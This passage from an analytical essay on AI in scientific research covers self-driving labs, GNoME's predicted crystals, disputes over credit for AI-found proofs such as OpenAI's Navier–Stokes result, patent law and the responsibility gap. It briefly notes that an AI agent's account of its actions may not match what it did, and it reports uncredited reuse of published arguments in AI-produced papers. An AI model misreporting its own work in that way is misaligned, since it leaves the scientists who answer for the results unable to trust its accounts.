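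Leeman and colleagues, who led the re-examination, thought about two thirds of A-Lab's compounds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), other researchers had already reported most of the rest.

A-Lab's developers have since corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The count is now 36 out of 57, or 63%, and includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

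The corrected result is still impressive as automation. A robotic laboratory planned and made dozens of compounds in 17 days, and its software usually identified them correctly by its developers' standard. But the experiment doesn't show that A-Lab can discover materials, which was the more exciting claim. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the uncorrected figure of 41 new compounds.

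### Hundreds of thousands of crystals on paper

A-Lab's developers chose targets that the Materials Project, a public database, lists as stable or nearly so. They cross-checked these against similar data from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME system predicts which crystals are stable. King reports that GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate structures, of which 381,000 are on the "convex hull". A compound is on the hull if no combination of other known or predicted compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy, so in principle it has no tendency to break down into them. The 2.2 million figure is the total before GNoME's predictions are compared with one another, so 381,000 is the better figure for stable crystals.

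Laboratories have confirmed under 0.2% of the predictions, according to Xinhua's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* ("From Tool to Partner", 2026). That would be fewer than about 760 crystals if the percentage refers to the 381,000, or 4,400 if it refers to all 2.2 million. Nobody has tried to make most of the predicted crystals, so the percentage is not a success rate.

To estimate a success rate, researchers have to choose some predicted compounds and try to make them. Di Gianluca and colleagues did this with 34 compounds from three public databases, all on or very near the hull. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week, and examined the products with X-rays.

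| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a new compound | 3 |
| The predicted structure, closely related to a known compound | 1 |
| The predicted structure, in a compound already reported | 2 |
| The right composition with a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A material with elements mixed on the same positions | 11 |
| A mixture of other materials | 11 |
| Something the group couldn't fully identify | 4 |

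Only three of the 34 (9%) were both new and as predicted. Some of the others might form by another method, so a failure here doesn't prove that the compound can't exist. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, since either the prediction or the recipe may be wrong.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of material. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a well-understood chemical family. Another group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Knowing where a prediction method works may therefore be more valuable than having more predictions.

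Even a stable new crystal may have no use. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME's candidates and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once.

### Language models that direct equipment

In a recent example, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. For this method, biologists break cells open, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA and various chemicals. The cost depends on the recipe, and there are too many possible recipes to test them all.

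GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, with people overseeing both. *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists? Paper sparks debate* (2026) reports that they tested more than 30,000 sets of conditions over six months, or about 165 a day, and cut the cost to 40% below the previous record. The model also wrote notebook entries. In Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, calls first seeing one a "really, really wild moment".

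It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. R&D World reports that the largest jump came when the team gave the model internet access, a computer and data analysis tools. The team also improved the DNA and the cell extract at the same time. Michael Jewett, whose lab held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his lab's and said it was difficult to know how much the lab's published work had helped GPT-5. The team would have had to change one thing at a time to separate these effects.

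The saving is still real, and it fits the idea that feedback is what matters. These reactions are small and numerous, and a machine can measure the product. For a language model, working under these conditions is closer to writing proofs than to designing a clinical trial.

Other laboratories search more narrowly. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes one that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. According to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack or spilled sample can still stop it, and a graduate student then gets a message at night and tries to fix the problem remotely, using the laboratory's cameras.

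Such laboratories are also becoming easier to connect. King reports that in 2025 a program called IvoryOS ran six different self-driving laboratories through the same web interface. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider this compatibility the field's main concrete advance so far, but point out that no system combines all the necessary parts. The systems that reason most independently leave the experiments to people, A-Lab's claims of novelty didn't hold up, and the systems that complete the whole cycle without people do so only on computers.

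### From a written protocol to the bench

King's complaint that AI-written protocols look complete but are unreliable also applies to many written by humans. One published protocol includes the step "incubate with shaking overnight at 30 °C". "Overnight" could mean 12 hours or 24, and "shaking" could mean 20 revolutions a minute or 400. An experienced biologist fills in such gaps from habit. A language model trained on published protocols has had little exposure to those habits, which may be why its instructions can read well and still fail.

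A robot needs an exact number for everything, and a wrong number can ruin the experiment or damage the machine. Ryan Kosai, chief technology officer of the laboratory software company Potato, told R&D World that getting volumes 95% right can "invalidate the whole experiment". On a standard plate with 96 wells, about five would be wrong, and nobody would know which five. Potato therefore lets a language model propose ideas but leaves volumes and robot movements to conventional software that gives the same answer every time.

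King considers it unsafe to turn prose into robot commands without checking them against the equipment, the chemicals in stock and the safety rules. In one recent system that King describes, agents translate published procedures into a formal language for chemistry, look for steps the equipment can't perform, and revise the instructions before anything runs.

LabOS instead leaves the physical work to a person. Le Cong of Stanford, Mengdi Wang of Princeton and their colleagues combined several AI agents with smart glasses. The agents search the literature, propose and criticise hypotheses, and design the experiment. While the scientist carries it out, the system monitors the work through the glasses, gives guidance and warns of any departure from the plan. Zhang reports that the team has used it to look for drug targets, find genes involved in cell fusion and modify stem cells.

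This could help with the Duhem–Quine problem. If an experiment fails and the video shows that the scientist skipped a washing step, there is less reason to blame the hypothesis. But video can't show that a reagent has gone bad. It would be useful to know how many mistakes LabOS catches and how often it raises a false alarm, since people tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

### The speed limit

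Suppose a project needs 40 weeks of reading, planning and analysis, and 60 weeks of experiments. If AI does everything except the experiments a hundred times faster, the project still takes 60.4 weeks instead of 100.

If the work that takes up a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here p is 0.4 and s is 100, so the project becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.4/100), or about 1.66, times faster. Even infinitely fast reasoning would only raise this to 1.67, so there is almost nothing to gain from making the AI even faster.

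The usual reply is that better reasoning also reduces the number of experiments. If r is the share of the experimental time that remains, the formula becomes 1/((1 − p)r + p/s):

| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 100 times faster | 60.4 weeks | 1.66 |
| The same, with half the experimental time | 30.4 weeks | 3.29 |
| The same, with a tenth of the experimental time | 6.4 weeks | 15.6 |

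This is a strong reply, and there is some evidence for it. King describes BATCHIE, a system that chooses which drug combinations to test. In a 2025 study of 206 drugs and 16 cell types, it made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments. The 206 drugs form 21,115 pairs, so testing every pair on every cell type would take 337,840 experiments, even at a single dose.

But no sensible scientist would test every pair, so the saving isn't 25-fold in practice. The fair comparison is with the experiments a good scientist would have chosen. In an early test of Adam's method, King's group found it much more efficient than choosing experiments at random, but only "competitive with" human choices. Current systems may do better, but that would need to be measured.

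Robots can also shorten experiments. So far this seems to have helped individual laboratories more than whole fields. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials. Predictions still outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* ("MIT and Google Release a Major Report", 2026) describes a similar conclusion, that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate and experiments the new bottleneck.

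Some experiments can't go much faster, however well a system chooses them. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company seeks regulators' approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

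Much of that time depends on the patients. Lung scarring usually gets worse over months and years, so researchers have to wait to see whether the drug slows it. Testing safety also requires many patients. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

AI could shorten some of this by finding suitable patients sooner or by identifying an early sign that predicts the later outcome. But researchers would first have to show that the sign is reliable by following other patients long enough to compare the sign with the outcome. AI could probably save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail after years of testing. There is little evidence yet of how well it can do this. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that regulators had not approved any drug discovered with AI.

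## Who gets credit when AI supplies the main idea?

Calling a drug "discovered with AI" leaves open who should get the credit for it. "Credit" can mean at least four things:

| | What it settles | Can it belong to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Whose name is on the paper, and who answers for it | No, under the main publishing rules |
| Contribution | Who or what did each part of the work | Yes |
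| Inventorship | Who conceived a patentable invention | No, in the United States and the United Kingdom |
| Ownership | Who may control the result and profit from it | No |

Ownership, inventorship, authorship and contribution are often split among different parties. A drug company may own the patent on a molecule that one of its chemists invented, and a technician may contribute to a paper without being an author.

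### Why AI systems can't be authors

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- contribute substantially to the idea or design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
- draft the paper or review it critically;
- approve the final version;
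- agree to be accountable for all of it, and so to make sure that somebody investigates any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Anyone who meets only some of ICMJE's authorship criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Scientists who use AI must disclose how they used it. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January but kept the ban on AI authors.

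The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same position and adds that an AI system can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

Mathematicians are not bound by medical journals' rules, but the group behind Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia also holds that only people should be authors. Feng and colleagues apply this even when an AI system's contribution would traditionally have earned a person co-authorship. They argue that an author is accountable for everything in the paper, and that only people can bear that responsibility. People therefore wrote the final versions of all the group's papers, starting from Aletheia's output.

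This gives an odd result for the paper on eigenweights, in which Aletheia produced all the mathematics. A person can easily meet the last three of ICMJE's conditions by posing a question, checking the answer and writing it up, but this work meets the first condition only on a generous reading. The person is a proper guarantor, someone who vouches for the paper and answers for its errors, but did not make the discovery.

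### The case for crediting the system

Readers use a paper's author list to see whom to ask about the work and whom to credit for it. These are usually the same people when humans do all the work, but not when an AI system supplies the main idea. If the list then names only humans, readers will credit them with the idea.

The opposing view is that credit should record who or what caused a discovery, whether or not they can answer for the consequences. Such a record would help universities, which hire people for their ideas, because a mathematician who came up with her own ideas shouldn't lose a job to someone who got theirs from a model. It would also help scientists, who need to know what AI systems can do and will underestimate them if papers leave out their contributions.

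Journals already give credit to people who can't be accountable. If a scientist dies before a paper comes out, the co-authors normally keep the scientist's name on it. The scientist can't approve the final version or correct a mistake, but leaving the name off would be unjust.

If credit records what caused a result, the list of causes has no obvious place to stop. A model's idea may combine the ideas of several mathematicians whose papers were in its training data, so crediting the model alone could leave out the people who most deserve credit. The model also gains nothing from being an author, but the company that sells it gets advertising from every paper that lists it.

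These objections apply to listing an AI system as an author, but not to stating what it did. King proposes a compromise in which the system has a citable identity, the paper states the system's contribution, and humans act as guarantors. The identity would have to specify the exact version, because a name like "Gemini" covers many models. Journals could adopt this without changing their authorship rules, as long as papers cite the system as software.

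### Ten results and some missing citations

Feng and colleagues' second reason for wanting human authors is that authors must credit earlier work adequately and accurately, which no formal check of a proof can guarantee. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, after releasing ten results by its model Astra with proofs checked in Lean. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

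One OpenAI paper improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the paper presented the argument as new. Miller calls the pattern "completely systematic" and says it "points to research misconduct".

The other result answers the question of whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra found a group that isn't. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, calls the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

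Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blames the company's publicity. In its original announcement, OpenAI claimed that nobody had made progress on the central question in any of the ten problems for at least ten years. The company later corrected this.

Miller's complaint is the more serious of the two, because it concerns the paper itself and an argument that a proof depends on. It is less clear whether it amounts to misconduct. Institutions usually don't count honest mistakes as misconduct, and a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it. But OpenAI could have asked specialists to look for earlier work before it published nearly 250 pages. A human author would have to explain not doing this, but nobody can hold Astra responsible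 for it.

### The Navier–Stokes result

A month later, OpenAI was in a much larger dispute. On 8 September it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

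Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν measures its viscosity and f is any external force. The first two terms together are the fluid's acceleration. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

The official problem has four versions, and settling any of them is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force never blows up. Versions C and D require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force.

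Someone looking for an example can choose almost any motion, including one that blows up, and use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce it. Normally f becomes infinite too, which makes the example useless. It is hard to find a motion for which the terms on the left of the equation become infinite but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's agents found one, a vortex that spirals inward and spins faster as it gets longer and thinner.

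According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It assigned a new internal model to all the open ones, giving different versions of each to different groups of agents. It also gave them some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that an Euler fluid can blow up with no outside force.

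The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check the proof in Lean. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

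### Where did the idea come from?

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had been working together privately, with help from several companies' AI models, and on 15 August they had shown that an Euler fluid can blow up under a smooth force.

Buckmaster credits the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains how it works. One starts with a simple flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying waves in one place. The larger flow amplifies the waves exponentially until they dominate, at which point still smaller waves repeat the process. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced blow-ups with forces that were not fully smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with what Tao describes as significant AI input,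 produced one with a smooth force.

Both sides agree that the rumour led OpenAI to start, though OpenAI says it realised only later whom the rumour was about. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had anything more than a rumour.

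Buckmaster has two reasons to suspect that OpenAI used his data. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying to make a fluid blow up with a smooth force, so he wrote that it was "a bright red flag" to hear that OpenAI's result was "forced". He had also put all his drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them, and says he got no answer. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

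OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem...*, the company categorically ruled out that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had influenced the system, even through training.

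The similar approach has an innocent explanation. Blow-up with a smooth force is part of the official problem, so a company trying all four versions would have tried it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their work, and the agents could have found it in the stored copy of the internet they had access to. OpenAI's paper cites them, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) describes the paper's strategy as closely related to the one they and Fan Zheng had suggested.

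There is less evidence about the training data. OpenAI's stronger denial covers the period of the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster says the drafts went into Codex throughout the project, which lasted most of a year. Outsiders can't check what the company trained its model on. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which seems the only way to settle the matter.

Even if OpenAI had only the rumour and none of the mathematics, it still gained from the pair's work. The rumour suggested that a famous problem was within reach, which is useful to anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars of computing. Scientists don't normally credit each other for this kind of hint, perhaps because a human rival who heard a rumour in September could rarely finish first. Tao warned that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising ideas, which would do "serious long-term damage" to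 the field.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, doubts that the problem is new. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that mathematicians have always sometimes used other people's ideas, occasionally without realising it. Someone forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" what they heard, a little like a model that had the conversation in its training data. This is a fair point about human behaviour, but a company that receives thousands of mathematicians' drafts could lose track of the sources of far more ideas than one person could.

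The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him alone to write the paper on OpenAI's result. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, twice pushed to remove Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". If Buckmaster's account is right, OpenAI was offering to make him the author of a proof even though he had neither seen it nor used the model that found it.

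Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They do seem to deserve the credit for the strategy. OpenAI's system still deserves credit for the proof, because many people knew the strategy and nobody else had made it work for Navier–Stokes. The company says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

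### The November proofs

A blow-up with an outside force was enough to solve the official problem, but it left open whether a fluid could blow up on its own. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge showed that it can. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. OpenAI's agents had already answered that question in September.

The Euler and Navier–Stokes papers both relied heavily on AI, and both have versions checked in Lean. But Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, distinguishes them by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler paper is ready for mathematicians to read. The Navier–Stokes paper is readable and its general strategy is clear, but the proof still needs a professional write-up. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats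 its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close by.

The proof in Tao's third example is much harder to read. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and other mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy when Tao wrote.

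Alpöge can vouch that Lean accepted the proof, and Tao is glad there is a human to talk to about it. But mathematicians also expect an author to explain why a theorem is true. As of November, no one had done this for the Riemann hypothesis, and whoever does will also deserve a good deal of credit, even though it has already been proved.

### An interaction card

Much of the September dispute was about who had told the system what, and when. Feng and colleagues propose publishing "human-AI interaction cards" that show how a result came about. OpenAI's account contains enough detail to fill in a simple one for its Navier–Stokes proof:

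| Part of the work | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ideas | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng suggested a closely related strategy | |
| Choosing the problem | Tried all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour | |
| Stating the problem | Gave different versions to different groups of agents | |
| Easier problem | Suggested the Euler equations, among others | Found a blow-up without an outside force |
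| Direction | Moved agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution | |
| Sharing insights | Decided to pass insights between groups | Produced the insights; Codex consolidated them |
| Proof | | Found by a group of about 10,000 agents |
| Formal check | | GPT-6 Astra, in Lean |
| Answering for errors | OpenAI as a company | |

People made several important decisions, but the table lists no mathematical idea from anyone at OpenAI. The company says the system supplied the decisive construction, while people chose the problem and managed the effort. Buckmaster says he was first told that the model had only been given the problem statement, and learned later in the conversation that a whole team had been involved. A card would have spared both sides from having to work this out on a call.

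A card is only as reliable as the records behind it. In this case, it would need the dated prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even then, it couldn't settle the question about training data, because prompts don't show what data OpenAI trained the model on.

The last row also has a problem, because OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author. ICMJE allows a group to publish under its own name but requires it to identify the members who take responsibility, so that readers know whom to contact with questions.

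### How should companies release results?

On 29 September, a group called AGMAI published recommendations for AI companies, after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) treats papers differently depending on whether anybody understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it in the usual way, with peer review and talks. If nobody does, the company should:

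- search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently;
- write the proof up in the style of a normal mathematical paper;
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- have the proof formally checked as far as possible;
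- explain how AI came to be used on that problem and, if it releases many results at once, how many comparable problems the models failed to solve.

AGMAI also wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding their results, and existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money. It would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on private models at all.

The literature search directly addresses Miller's complaint. OpenAI did disclose the Navier–Stokes rumour, but the requirement to explain how a problem was chosen would have put it on record from the start. Reporting failed attempts would let readers work out a success rate, as they can for Aletheia's attempts at the Erdős problems. Companies can ignore all of this, but they have some reason not to, because they need mathematicians to check their results and take them seriously.

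### What mathematicians disclose about their own use

Companies are not the only ones who leave out details. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper posted to two sections of a public repository between 14 and 18 September 2026 and looked for a statement about AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, gives the results:

| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Share of all 152 |
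|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks the last figure probably underestimates actual use. The share would be 91% if every paper without a statement had used AI for its mathematics. Among the 67 papers with a statement it is 79%, but that could easily be too high for the rest, because mathematicians who haven't used AI may see no reason to say so. The count also covers only one week and two fields.

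De Bie wrote to the authors about all 152 papers and received 33 replies. Several promised to add a statement on AI use, while some refused on principle to name the model they had used. De Bie recommends that the statement, like a methods section, specify the model, the theorems or sections it helped with, and whether it was used to explore, prove or review. De Bie also recommends that authors who didn't use AI say so, and that anyone with money or early access from an AI company disclose it. The publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

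A disclosure requirement may not achieve much by itself. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required disclosure. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) recalls receiving 42 papers, at least 12 of which were low in quality and relied heavily on AI. One of them got good marks from experts who read its polished opening pages, but its later proofs had no substance.

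Another team admitted that they had never read the paper they submitted. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could get past the referees, and planned to train their model on the feedback. They met none of the conditions for vouching for a paper, but the conference's rules had little effect because they were vague and the organisers rarely punished violations. Kretschmer still wants mandatory, detailed disclosure as part of the solution. Without it, referees can't tell which papers need the closest reading, and authors who disclose their use of AI may look worse than those who hide it.

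### Patents

Patent law raises the same question, with money at stake. In 2018, Stephen Thaler applied for two British patents and named DABUS, an AI system he owned, as the inventor of both. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him on two points.

The court held that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a natural person (a human being). It also held that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to a patent. Thaler had relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing can own what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that the doctrine doesn't apply because an invention isn't tangible property.

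The court did not decide whether DABUS had invented anything, because nobody in the case could challenge Thaler's account. It also left open whether the law should allow patents on inventions made by machines.

American courts have likewise held that only people can be inventors. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. Under the new *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the test for every invention is whether a person conceived it. Conception means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention, so a general goal or research plan is not enough. AI systems may "generate ideas", but the office still classes them as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases.

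The USPTO's 2024 guidance used a test for joint inventors, which asks whether each person made a significant contribution. The agency withdrew the test for people working alone with AI, reasoning that a machine can't be a joint inventor, so there is nobody to compare the person with.

Credit is easy to assign when a chemist has the idea and a system does the calculations. The guidance doesn't address the case where the system proposes a complete molecule and explains how to make it, and the chemist reads and understands the proposal. The chemist can then describe the invention in full detail, which the patent office treats as important evidence of conception, but the idea came from the system.

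The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Thaler lost in Britain after insisting that his AI system had done all the inventing. An applicant who says less about the AI has a better chance of getting a patent. Companies therefore have a reason to understate what their systems contributed when they apply for patents, and to overstate it when they want publicity. A dated record of what the system contributed would make it harder to do either.

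### Credit at each stage

The rules on authorship can stay the same at every stage, because people always have to answer for the paper. What a paper should tell its readers about the system's part depends on the role it played:

| Role of the system | What the paper should report | What the human authors can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name and version, in the methods | The idea, the work and the interpretation |
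| Assistant | Also which steps it carried out and how people checked them | The idea and the interpretation |
| Collaborator | Also which essential ideas it supplied, with an interaction card | Their own share of the ideas, and the checking |
| Autonomous collaborator | Also how it came to choose the question, with a full provenance record | Checking, explaining and vouching for the result |

A paper should credit a collaborator's ideas where it presents them, not only in a note at the end. A reader who learns on the first page that an AI system proposed the strategy will not credit the wrong person later. The paper should also trace the idea to earlier papers where possible, since the system's most useful contribution may have been combining them.

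Khanna, Putterman and Song's paper on minimum spanning trees is a good model for the later stages because it states plainly which part was the AI's and which was theirs. Universities and prize committees would have to learn to value checking and explaining a machine's ideas, because researchers will be reluctant to describe their role so plainly if doing so loses them a job.

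## Who answers for mistakes and harm?

A scientist who signs a paper promises to answer for its errors. That promise is reasonable if the scientist chose every step of the work, but harder to keep if an AI system chose the steps. Few people who publish findings from the AI system Kosmos, for instance, will have read all the code behind them. With an autonomous collaborator, the scientist may not even have chosen the research question.

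### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee it and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control.
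3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is.

The second premise fits language models fairly well. Nobody wrote the rules they follow, and a company can't predict exactly what its model will do with a particular dataset. Few people would dispute the fourth premise for current systems. King points out that an AI system can't lose a professional licence, go to prison or compensate anybody. Most replies therefore concern the first premise.

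People don't have to foresee the exact mistake to be responsible for it. If a dog has already bitten two neighbours, its owner is responsible for letting it loose, even without knowing whom it will bite next. Experts found about a fifth of Kosmos's statements inaccurate, so a scientist who publishes its reports unchecked can foresee that some of the claims will be wrong. This reasoning covers most errors in research, because developers and users usually know what kinds of mistake a system makes, but it doesn't cover a kind that nobody has seen before.

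The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that machines such as self-driving cars act under human supervision, and that their supervisors are responsible for what they do. The closest comparison in science is a laboratory head who answers for a student's work. But the head can ask the student what happened, whereas an AI agent's explanation may not match what it did. The agent also can't take any of the blame, as a student would.

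A third reply is to separate compensation from blame. In many countries, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Legislators could make similar rules for AI, so that somebody always has to pay, even when nobody is to blame.

That may be acceptable, since careful scientists have always made some honest mistakes. Adam could have reached its probably mistaken conclusion about the glutaminase gene without anyone being careless, but somebody still had to correct the record. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates blame from the duties to explain what happened, answer to the public and prevent harm. Institutions can assign these duties in advance, even if they can't always find someone to blame.

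### Who has which duty?

King thinks it is too simple to hold the scientist who "presses the final button" responsible for everything. A discovery made with AI depends on a long chain of people and organisations. It starts with the developers of the model, the suppliers of its training data, and the makers of the scientific software and databases it uses. Integrators then connect these parts into one system, and operators run the laboratory or cloud service. The chain continues through the research institution, the principal investigator who leads the project and the individual user to funders, publishers and regulators.

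Others would assign responsibility to fewer parties. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a report on digital research into the universe and matter, holds users responsible for results they get from software. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) holds users' institutions and funders responsible as well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects whoever created the system to take both responsibility and credit, at least at first.

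These views conflict less than they seem to, because responsibility involves several jobs. Readers need someone to vouch for the paper, an injured person needs someone who can pay, and a faulty model needs someone who can fix it. King suggests four grounds for deciding who should do what:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Control over the action | An operator decides whether the robots run |
| Knowledge of the risk, or being able to foresee it | A developer's tests reveal a flaw that users can't see |
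| Ability to prevent or reduce the harm | A principal investigator can hold back a doubtful paper |
| A formal duty | A safety officer's job includes approving experiments |

If a developer knows about a flaw and a scientist controls the experiment, the developer has to give a clear warning and the scientist has to act on it.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects current practice to cover most questions of liability, because AI systems will work inside existing institutions. It also imagines AI systems giving each other tasks through smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. Such a contract could settle what happens if a badly specified task damages equipment, but a person or an organisation would still have to pay any compensation.

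### The responsibility map

King wants every institution to write a "responsibility map" before it deploys an autonomous system. The map lists who approves each kind of experiment, who monitors it, and who can stop it. It also lists who checks the conclusions, who investigates failures, who reports incidents, and who is legally and ethically responsible for the system.

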